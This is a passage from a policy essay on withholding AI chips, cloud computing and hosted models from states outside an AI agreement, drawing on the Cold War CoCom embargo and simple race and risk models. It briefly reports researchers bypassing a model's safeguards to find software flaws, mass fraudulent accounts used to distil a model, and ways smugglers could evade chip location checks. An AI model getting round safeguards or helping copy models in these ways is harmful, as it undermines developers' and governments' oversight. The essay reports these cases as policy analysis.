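A smuggler could keep a chip offline, or extract its secret key and have another machine answer location checks from Malaysia. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would be much harder than relabelling a crate. Many chips already in use would need a software update, which an owner of smuggled chips would refuse to install. Even when a check reveals a theft, the chip keeps working unless it also has a lock like those Belfield describes.

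Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. Every server that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba from Malaysia would have passed. To catch improper rentals, inspectors would need the data centre's customer records as well.

Honest buyers might resist the checks too. China's regulator raised the possibility of tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, and other governments may dislike having an American company know where their chips are. They might accept the checks more readily if an international agency ran the servers and passing freed them from licence requirements.

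## Withholding cloud access and models instead of chips

A supplier usually can't switch off a chip it finds in the wrong country, but a company that rents out computing, or sells access to a model it runs on its own servers, can cut off a customer the same day. An AI agreement might therefore have more leverage over its members if it gave them access to data centres and models rather than hardware.

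### Four inputs compared

| Input | How fast a cut-off takes effect | Whether suppliers can take it back | How easily the buyer can replace it | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Over years, as factories fall behind | Partly, by refusing parts and servicing | Almost impossible for EUV machines, easier for simpler tools | ASML alone for EUV; mainly American, Dutch and Japanese firms for other tools |
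| Chips | Over years, as old chips fail or fall behind | No, unless the chips have a built-in lock | Hard, because Huawei makes so few | A few designers and foundries, then every reseller |
| Rented computing | Hours or days | Yes, except for models the customer has already trained | Easy if any large provider will still rent | Cloud companies in many countries |
| Hosted models | Hours | Yes, except for what the customer has learned or copied | Fairly easy, since open-weight models are only months behind | A few leading developers and the cloud companies that resell their models |

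Suppliers can't take back most of the inputs that are hardest to replace. Chipmaking equipment is a partial exception because it needs regular servicing, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Disabling a former member's machines would stop its production of advanced chips, but the chips it had already made would keep working.

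A state can easily replace hosted models only if it has enough chips to run an open-weight model for its population. Withholding models therefore does more damage to a state that is also short of chips.

### A member that leaves with its chips

The penalty for leaving an AI agreement depends on what the country already has, whereas members of a climate club can impose the penalty tariff on the day a country leaves.

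Suppose AI computing is worth $10 billion a year to a member. If the member rents all of it and then leaves, it loses $10 billion a year at once, unless it can find another provider. If it owns the chips and a tenth of those still working fail each year, it loses about $1 billion a year after the first year and doesn't lose $5 billion a year until the seventh. It would also miss out on newer chips, so the true loss would grow faster, but a government that wanted to leave might not look that far ahead.

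The chips also let the country do what the agreement forbids. With 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Refusing to sell it next year's chips would come too late to prevent this. A government that planned to leave could also stockpile chips first, so the penalty would be weakest against the member that had prepared most carefully to break the rules.

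This is why the MIRI draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. In the notes to a version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It, the drafters say they are especially concerned about a country that joins, builds its own chip supply chain and then withdraws. Unlike a one-time shipment of 200,000 chips, a factory that makes 200,000 a year could give such a country a million within five years of leaving, if the country could keep the machines running.

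The draft ban on selling chips to outsiders doesn't by itself stop them from renting chips in member states, where inspectors would check that the chips weren't being used for forbidden training. The notes suggest that members could later ban these rentals, and access to hosted models, if necessary. Allowing rentals makes the initial penalty smaller, because outsiders can still pay for most permitted uses of AI, but it also leaves members with access they can cut off at once.

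### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the United States showed how fast model denial can work, in a dispute with an American company. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

In a letter received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule covered foreign persons in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says it did so within hours.

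The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later tested several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. The company was also in a long-running feud with the Pentagon, so security may not have been the government's only motive.

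The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and partly on rules about foreign military intelligence. But in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

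An agreement that relied on withholding American models would be safer if a new law authorised this. The US government's authority over chips is much better established than its authority over models, and its November 2026 rule on rented computing works by licensing the chips that go into data centres.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. According to Reddie (2026), the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again worldwide the next day.

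In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with computing power to test them. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos than American ones. Euronews reported the EU's access on 10 September in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

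*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was difficult to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is probably part of why the government relented, but it also got new safeguards first. The order covered one company, so a customer who lost Fable on Friday evening could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead. Members of an AI agreement would have to bind all the leading developers at once for a cut-off to seriously disadvantage states outside it.

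A club's members would also need to target such an order more precisely. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the order left an American cybercriminal with access but locked out a French or British specialist defending a power grid. A club would exclude particular states rather than all foreigners, but a company can't cut off one country's users without knowing which users those are. Developers would have to collect that information before the first dispute, or they might again have to choose between ignoring an order and shutting everyone out.

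### Company bans and copied models

Some developers already restrict access to their models by customers' location or ownership. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access from China to its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. When Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in 2025, one of its executives told the Financial Times that the ban would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

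These bans show that companies will sometimes deny access without a government order, but they make it harder for an agreement to keep a promise to restore access to states that join. A government can withdraw its own licence requirement on the day an outsider joins, but it can't so easily make a private company accept customers the company has chosen to refuse. Members would need the developers' consent in advance, or a law requiring developers to serve every member state.

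Users also get around the bans. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so they could train their own models on the answers. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which makes the copying hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

Developers can make this kind of distillation harder. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 automatically limited itself when it detected repeated attempts to build a "student model" from its answers. But once someone has made a copy, cutting off the account only prevents further copying. A member that expected to leave could spend its last months collecting answers to train a copy, much as it could stockpile chips, though the copy would normally be weaker than the original.

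### What allies said and what they spent

Politicians in allied countries reacted to the June order as though it were aimed at them. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

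The G7 summit began in France three days after the order. President Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

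On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised another €655 million for French AI so that France wouldn't depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut it off (Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026)). ICT Business' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push* quotes him naming Anthropic and says the money will run to 2030.

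Other European plans are larger, but governments had started work on them before the order.

| Plan | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| European Technological Sovereignty Package | A target of €422 billion over ten years, from sources not yet settled | Published on 3 June, nine days before the order |
| French AI investment | €655 million by 2030 | Announced four days after the order |
| At least seven AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres) | Up to €10 billion of public money, and a hoped-for €20 billion of private money | Call for tenders opened on 30 July, but the plan is older |
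| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory | More than €1 billion to start with | Launched on 2 December; a similar plan dates from November 2025 |

The gigafactory figures come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the laboratory's founders as France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and the European Commission. The laboratory seems to have grown out of the project described in Bertuzzi's *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026), which was supposed to start in March.

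The order therefore made it easier to argue for spending that Europe was already considering. Even the French announcement came so soon after the order that officials had probably prepared much of it beforehand. The sums are also small for frontier AI. EFAI's first €1 billion is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Horinger data centre has cost, although the laboratory can also use publicly owned computers. EFAI will start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, so Europe will depend on foreign models for some time.

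### Whether anyone will rely on a service that can disappear

Access is worth less to members if they can lose it overnight. Fortune (2026) describes many of Europe's largest companies as collateral damage in the dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Customers who fear a repeat can switch to European cloud services, but a Capgemini executive quoted in eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* said these can cost up to 40 percent more than the alternatives. For a company that spends €10 million a year, the extra €4 million is worth paying if it expects a €40 million disruption once every ten years.

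This kind of protection weakens the threat of expulsion by much more than it costs. Suppose hosted models are worth $10 billion a year to a member, and losing them suddenly would cause another $15 billion of disruption. Expulsion would cost the member $25 billion in the first year. If it spends $1 billion a year on a backup that reduces the disruption to $3 billion, expulsion would cost only $13 billion. The backup reduces the annual gain from membership by a tenth but cuts the first-year loss from expulsion by almost half.

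The backup is worth buying if the member puts the chance of a cut-off above about 8 percent a year ($1 billion ÷ $12 billion). A state that intends to keep the rules will buy it only if it fears losing access anyway, through a mistake or an unrelated dispute, and the June order gave it reason to fear both.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security problem, and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting down the services of its most profitable companies. He is probably right about the intention, but a hospital that loses its software suffers just as much if the cut-off was an accident. Reiners still wants the United States to guarantee access. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked for such a guarantee when he went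 to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but left without one.

The French AI and Digital Council says hosting American services in Europe might help in negotiations but couldn't prevent a cut-off. It gives the example of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

According to The Decoder, some European experts want a large joint investment in European models, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. If governments make that investment, they will probably fill many of their new data centres with Nvidia chips. The United States can't recall those chips, so it would have a weaker hold over its allies than before.

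Members could reduce this risk by publishing the grounds for a cut-off, letting a body other than the supplier's government decide whether a member had broken the rules, and giving notice, which could differ for each input. Three months' warning before a member lost ordinary access to hosted models would give its hospitals time to switch, and would add little danger if developers watched for copying. With the same warning, a member renting 100,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10²⁶ operations before losing access, so members would want to cut off large clusters immediately.

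## What the Cold War embargo shows about denial

Cutting off a hosted model is new, but governments have long withheld technology from rivals. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate restrictions on what communist states could buy.

The embargo came with no demand that the Soviet Union join anything. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, argues that Western governments meant it only to weaken the Soviet armed forces, never to change Soviet leaders' conduct. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1958 that such measures be judged by whether the other side's loss of military strength justifies the loss to one's own side (quoted in AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*). CoCom's record is therefore good evidence on whether suppliers can keep up a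 denial for decades, but Europe's neutral countries offer better evidence on whether denial gets states to join an agreement.

### A committee without a treaty

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Japan and six others had joined by 1953. By 1990 its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

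CoCom's members had no treaty and no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress, describes the arrangement as most likely a gentlemen's agreement that was probably never written down. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in their parliaments.

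CoCom kept three lists. Two covered munitions and nuclear goods, which caused little argument. The third covered industrial goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members needed the committee's permission to sell the most sensitive of these, could sell limited quantities of others, and only had to monitor and report sales of the rest. The allies kept the embargo going partly by agreeing to cover fewer goods. By one estimate, it covered 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 by July 1958. The number was about 150 in the 1970s.

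CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any one government could block another's sale of a listed item or keep a new item off the list. In 1977 members asked for 1,087 exceptions and CoCom refused only 31. The United States objected to 30 of those. It had made 419 of the requests itself, and none were refused. Some foreign officials and executives suspected Washington of delaying their cases to help American firms, though the slow American review process could also explain the delays.

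A government that badly wanted a sale could declare it a matter of national interest and go ahead. Members did this only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often, they kept awkward cases away from the committee.

### American aid and the China list

American aid gave the allies a strong early reason to cooperate. Under the Battle Act of 1951, any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist states risked losing that aid. The figures below come from the Office of Technology Assessment.

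| | US aid to Western Europe ($bn) | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1953 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If Western Europe had refused to join the embargo in 1949, it would have risked $6.3 billion of aid to protect $1.8 billion of trade. By 1955 the trade was larger than the aid, though the profit on that trade was surely still smaller than the aid.

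No president cut off aid under the act. The act allowed aid to continue if stopping it would harm American security, and cutting off a NATO ally during the Cold War nearly always would. The United States could also approve an ally's sale in CoCom and then cite that approval as a reason to continue aid. The act may still have discouraged some sales, because the State Department had to tell Congress which goods each country had sold, where they had gone and what they were worth.

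The allies' first serious split was over China. During the Korean War they embargoed more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade with China, partly for the sake of Hong Kong, and argued that China could get the extra items through the Soviet Union anyway. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same embargo list to both countries, and most other allies soon did the same. The United States kept its own near-total ban on trade with China until 1971, but it didn't punish Britain.

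### The pipeline and the milling machines

American presidents sometimes used export controls to punish Soviet conduct, which the allies were less willing to support. In July 1978, after Soviet courts convicted several dissidents, President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

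CoCom members did agree on one joint response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which was to stop approving exceptions for the Soviet Union. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, from the National Academies, describes the policy as still in force in 1987.

The worst dispute was over a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licence. Some of these companies had already signed contracts, and Britain and France ordered firms to deliver anyway. Washington then cut several of them off from American goods. European leaders pointed out that the United States was still selling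 grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan withdrew the order on 13 November in return for an allied review of East–West trade, and the gas began to flow in 1984.

The order was much like today's foreign direct product rule, but it lasted less than five months because European governments as well as companies refused to accept it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concludes that the dispute damaged long-standing commercial relationships and made the United States look like an unreliable supplier.

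The allies reacted differently when companies broke rules that everyone had accepted. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the control computers. After the sales became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The next year Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred their parent companies from most US government contracts.

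Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and hired more inspectors instead of defending the sales as Europe had defended the pipeline. In January 1988 CoCom set up a group to bring members' licensing and enforcement up to a common standard, and in June 1990 the members agreed to meet that standard by April 1991. The damage from the sales is harder to judge, because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

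### How far Soviet computers lagged

CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares the dates on which the United States and the Soviet Union first delivered similar civilian products.

| Technology | Soviet lag in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
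| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

Delivery dates alone understate the American lead, because the Soviet Union also made fewer and worse machines. For mainframes, the CIA added about four years to the lead to account for this. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

The CIA believed the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, while the shortage delayed other users. Missile defence was a partial exception because it needed supercomputers.

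In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base their main family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360, which let them use IBM's software and avoid the risk of a design that didn't work. According to Time, KGB agents evidently took one of the machines from West Germany. But the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) finds that technical information helped the designers more than the IBM hardware they obtained. Some of that information was openly available, and an embargo on machines can do little to keep states from getting published material such as manuals.

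Copying also meant waiting for IBM to release something new. The CIA put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and predicted that by the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models from the early 1970s.

### How much the Soviet economy was to blame

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) attributes much of the lag to Soviet choices. The Soviet Union was nearly level at the start. It had a working stored-program computer in 1951, two years after Britain built the first, and in 1953 it became the third country to put a computer into serial production. But its leaders saw little use for computers beyond scientific and engineering calculations. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the military's M-20 and M-220 machines in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

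The Soviet Union also failed to use much of the Western technology it could have had. It restricted its specialists' travel abroad, so they missed the personal contacts through which engineers learn best. Factories earned rewards for the number of processors they made and had little reason to care whether customers could use them. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its computer for three hours a day, against a target of 15. The room had no air conditioning, and the computer kept overheating.

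Even a complete foreign factory didn't always help. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits of computer memory a year. In its first 18 months the plant made fewer than 8 million, or less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

Neither Goodman nor the CIA estimates how much of the lag the embargo caused. The embargo probably mattered most in manufacturing, since the CIA thought Western or Japanese production lines or detailed know-how could temporarily narrow particular gaps. But the agency lists mainly domestic causes, such as rigid planning, secrecy between institutes and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information. The Soviet Union would probably have been years behind even without the embargo.

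### Neutral states that adopted controls

Denial persuaded some states to cooperate. Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom, but both made industrial goods that could replace what its members withheld from the Soviet bloc. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen 2019) describes how the United States put pressure on the two countries by delaying supplies to them.

In October 1950 Sweden agreed not to pass Western strategic goods on to the Soviet Union. The United States wanted Sweden to restrict exports of Swedish-made goods too, so it limited and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 Sweden unofficially assured the United States that it would avoid such exports if possible. The United States also blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods, and that July Switzerland agreed to cut its exports of many strategic items to the communist states to an "essential"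 level.

This is the closest Cold War precedent for conditional denial, but the terms were easy for Switzerland and Sweden to accept. Switzerland earned little from trade with the East, and many Swiss and Swedish officials feared the Soviet Union anyway. Secrecy let both countries keep calling themselves neutral. Sweden told its companies to blame a lack of capacity or raw materials when they turned down communist customers. A state that joined an AI agreement would have to let inspectors into its data centres, and those inspections would be much harder to hide.

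The controls were also incomplete. Jensen-Eriksen notes that Europe's neutral countries supplied about half of the non-communist world's exports to the European communist states during the Korean War, and nearly 40 percent at the end of the 1950s.

### Easier licences under section 5(k)

By the 1980s the United States relied more on rewards. Newly industrialising countries could make many of the goods on CoCom's lists, so members had to either remove those goods or persuade the countries to control them. Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act, as Congress amended it in 1985, offered easier American licensing to non-members that agreed to restrictions comparable to CoCom's. CoCom asked these countries to do five things:

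- issue documents certifying that imports had reached the approved buyer
- control re-exports of listed goods from CoCom countries
- control exports of listed goods made at home
- cooperate with checks on buyers before licensing and after shipment
- help enforce the rules, including in free-trade zones

American officials granted the benefits gradually as countries made progress. One was a decision on most licence applications within 15 working days, or 30 if officials asked for more time. Others let companies export or re-export certain goods without seeking permission each time. The National Academies list nine benefits, including one for trade among CoCom members that the United States had not yet finalised.

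| Country | Benefits received by late 1990 |
|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8 |
| Finland | 8 |
| Austria | 4, with more expected by the end of the year |
| Sweden | 3 |
| Singapore | 2 |
| South Korea | None yet; 2 due after its parliament ratified an agreement in 1989 |

States, including some that belonged to no Western alliance, were therefore willing to adopt controls in return for better access. But the rewards were modest. If an American machine earns its buyer $1,000 a day, getting the licence 45 days sooner is worth $45,000 once, whereas a refusal costs $1,000 every day until the buyer finds a substitute.

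States that didn't cooperate faced "no real penalty", according to the National Academies. Most other CoCom members rarely restricted sales of listed industrial goods to non-communist countries, so buyers could often turn to West Germany or Japan instead. The United States also weakened its own offer in 1988, when Congress expanded a general licence for the whole non-communist world and made one of the 5(k) benefits almost redundant.

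CoCom eventually made a similar offer to former targets. In June 1990 it agreed to ease some restrictions on Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, and later to give much better terms to countries that posed less of a threat and protected the technology they imported. It took Hungary off its list of restricted destinations in 1992. But CoCom was rewarding the collapse of communist rule there, which had already happened for other reasons.

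### The Soviet Union then and China now

The conditions for denying AI inputs to China differ from CoCom's in at least four ways.

| | Cold War embargo | AI inputs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Little trade between the blocs, especially early on | ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue to come from China |
| Suppliers | 17 member states by 1990, plus neutral countries | One maker of EUV machines and three main makers of high-bandwidth memory |
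| Obsolescence | Copies of IBM mainframes arrived 7 to 8 years late and were still useful | Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about 18 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as its V100 of 2017 |
| Target's own industry | Microprocessor output perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the non-communist world's in 1983 | Huawei's AI computing output less than 4 percent of Nvidia's |

The Jamestown Foundation (2023) argues that the Soviet Union's self-imposed isolation made CoCom's controls easier to enforce, because there was so little trade to watch. China's companies buy and sell around the world, so suppliers give up more business under controls and smugglers have more shipments to hide among. But controls on China need far fewer governments to cooperate than CoCom did.

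Rapid progress in chips makes denial hurt sooner, since a country seven years behind would now have chips far weaker than the best available. It also requires officials to update their control lists more often. CoCom took three or four years to review its lists, and Nvidia might release two generations of chips in that time.

China's industry makes few advanced AI chips but is otherwise very different from the Soviet one. Its companies compete for customers, and its engineers follow foreign research closely. If Soviet computing lagged mainly because of the Soviet economy, denial alone should set China back less than one might expect from the Cold War record.

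The United States has also lost the veto that CoCom gave it over its allies' sales. CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994 (Bureau of Export Administration, 1994). The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, includes Russia and lets each government make its own licensing decisions. Supplier states that wanted to withhold chips from every state outside an AI agreement would have to set up a new committee and decide whether any member could block the others' sales.

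## Whether excluding states makes AI more or less dangerous

CoCom could hold back Soviet computing without making each Soviet computer more dangerous. Denying chips to a frontier AI developer will probably make its systems weaker, but it may also make each one more dangerous, because its engineers may take fewer precautions and the members of an agreement may know less about what the developer is building.

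### Fewer teams and a longer lead

A chip shortage limits how many developers in an excluded state can reach the frontier, and how many copies of a model that state can run for cyberattacks or other misuse. It also lengthens the members' lead, and they could use part of that lead to work on safety, as Amodei hopes.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of teams and the size of the lead affect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success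 is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and enmity, e, is 1. The runner-up loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level, s, is no higher than its lead. If it is 0.4 ahead, it sets s at 0.4 and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it is 1 ahead, it can be completely safe. For other levels of enmity, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the average gap between the best two, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams.

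If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety by a small amount x. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en). The table applies the formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

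| Teams | Disaster risk if no capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Removing a team therefore lowers the risk, but so does reducing enmity. With three teams and all capabilities known, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 53 to 32 percent. If exclusion then removes one of the three teams but resentment pushes e back up to 1, the risk rises from 32 to 42 percent. Exclusion makes this race safer only if e stays below about 0.72. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects to reduce both enmity and the number of teams, but this is hard to do with a state that members are shutting out.

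Despite the controls, China still has at least seven developers whose systems pose serious security challenges for the United States, according to CNAS (2026). A worse chip shortage might lead Beijing to concentrate its chips in one or two of them, which would leave fewer teams but make the leading one stronger.

In the model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of an accident. In reality, an outsider that reaches a dangerous level of capability nine months late can still have one. The finding that ignorance makes the race safer may not apply to inspections, because it concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. Inspectors would mainly check precautions, which nobody in the model can do.

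### Unmonitored chips and open weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk to where it is harder to see, because people turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and models they can run on their own machines. Gomes is mainly concerned with poorer countries, which can't train frontier models and rely on downloading them.

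Some of the evidence comes from companies. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that people get around bans, but not that bans make AI more dangerous. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop escapes supervision but may not be able to do much harm with it.

Gomes would rather sell chips widely with tamper-resistant hardware that logs large training runs and limits the chip if its owner stops checking in. Gomes accepts that chips without this hardware would stay in use for years. A state that had to build its own chips would have no reason to add the hardware, so members would be unable to monitor computing that they could have monitored if they had sold it the chips. That loss would be small today, because few of the chips members export can report how they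 are used.

A state outside the agreement that has too few chips to serve foreign customers can still publish its models and let the customers supply the computing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* links China's support for open weights to the export bans, its domestic chip industry and its influence in developing countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked among the top three models on one index and costs much less to run than the leading American models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

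A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed one's, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Chip controls may slow the training of the next model, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they can't stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

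It is unclear how much of this openness results from denial, since OpenAI has also published open-weight models and the US government's 2025 AI plan supports them. Beijing may also be growing more cautious. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. In October, Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* on new Chinese export controls on AI, which it doesn't expect to end open-weight releases. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* couldn't tell whether the early discussion of such controls came from worry about unsafe models or about losing Chinese know-how.

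### When lower capability and lower care cancel out

A simple risk model shows how much care an outsider would have to give up before denial backfired. Let c be the outsider's capability, with the members' frontier set at 1, and let s be its care, from 0 to 1. Its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is h × c × (1 − s), where h is 10 percent, an invented figure for the yearly risk from a frontier developer that takes no precautions.

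Suppose the capability that makes AI dangerous doubles every year. Then c, the outsider's capability as a fraction of the leader's, is about 0.8 for an outsider four months behind and 0.6 for one nine months behind. Four months matches the recent lag for open-weight models, and nine months matches the lag some forecasters expect for Chinese developers under tighter controls. The levels of care are invented.

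| | Outsider's c | Outsider's care | Members' care | Outsider's risk | Members' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Denial, care unchanged | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Denial, care falls to break-even | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| Denial, care halves | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 4.2% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Care halves, but members use their lead | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

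If denial cuts the outsider's capability by a fraction d, the outsider's risk stays the same when 1 − s grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d). In the table, d is a quarter, so denial makes the outsider more dangerous only if 1 − s grows by more than a third, from 0.40 to above 0.53.

If an outsider is very careful, a much smaller drop in care cancels the benefit of denial. If its care starts at 0.9, a fall to 0.87 is enough. An outsider that starts at 0.2 could abandon every precaution and still be less dangerous than before, because it had so little care to lose. Denial is therefore most likely to backfire against the most careful states, which members have least reason to fear.

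The break-even point also depends on how risk grows with capability. If risk grows with the square of capability, care would have to fall from 0.60 to 0.29 to cancel the benefit of denial. If the danger instead begins at a fixed level of capability, denial only delays the outsider from reaching that level by five months, and the outsider may be less careful when it does.

A climate club doesn't face this trade-off because, in Nordhaus's model, each ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage regardless of who emits it or how other countries have treated the emitter. A tariff that fails to persuade an outsider to join may reduce trade or provoke retaliation, but it doesn't make the outsider's next ton more harmful.

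Denial could also raise an outsider's care if better precautions would restore its chips, as under Belfield's plan.

### How far the controls have held China back

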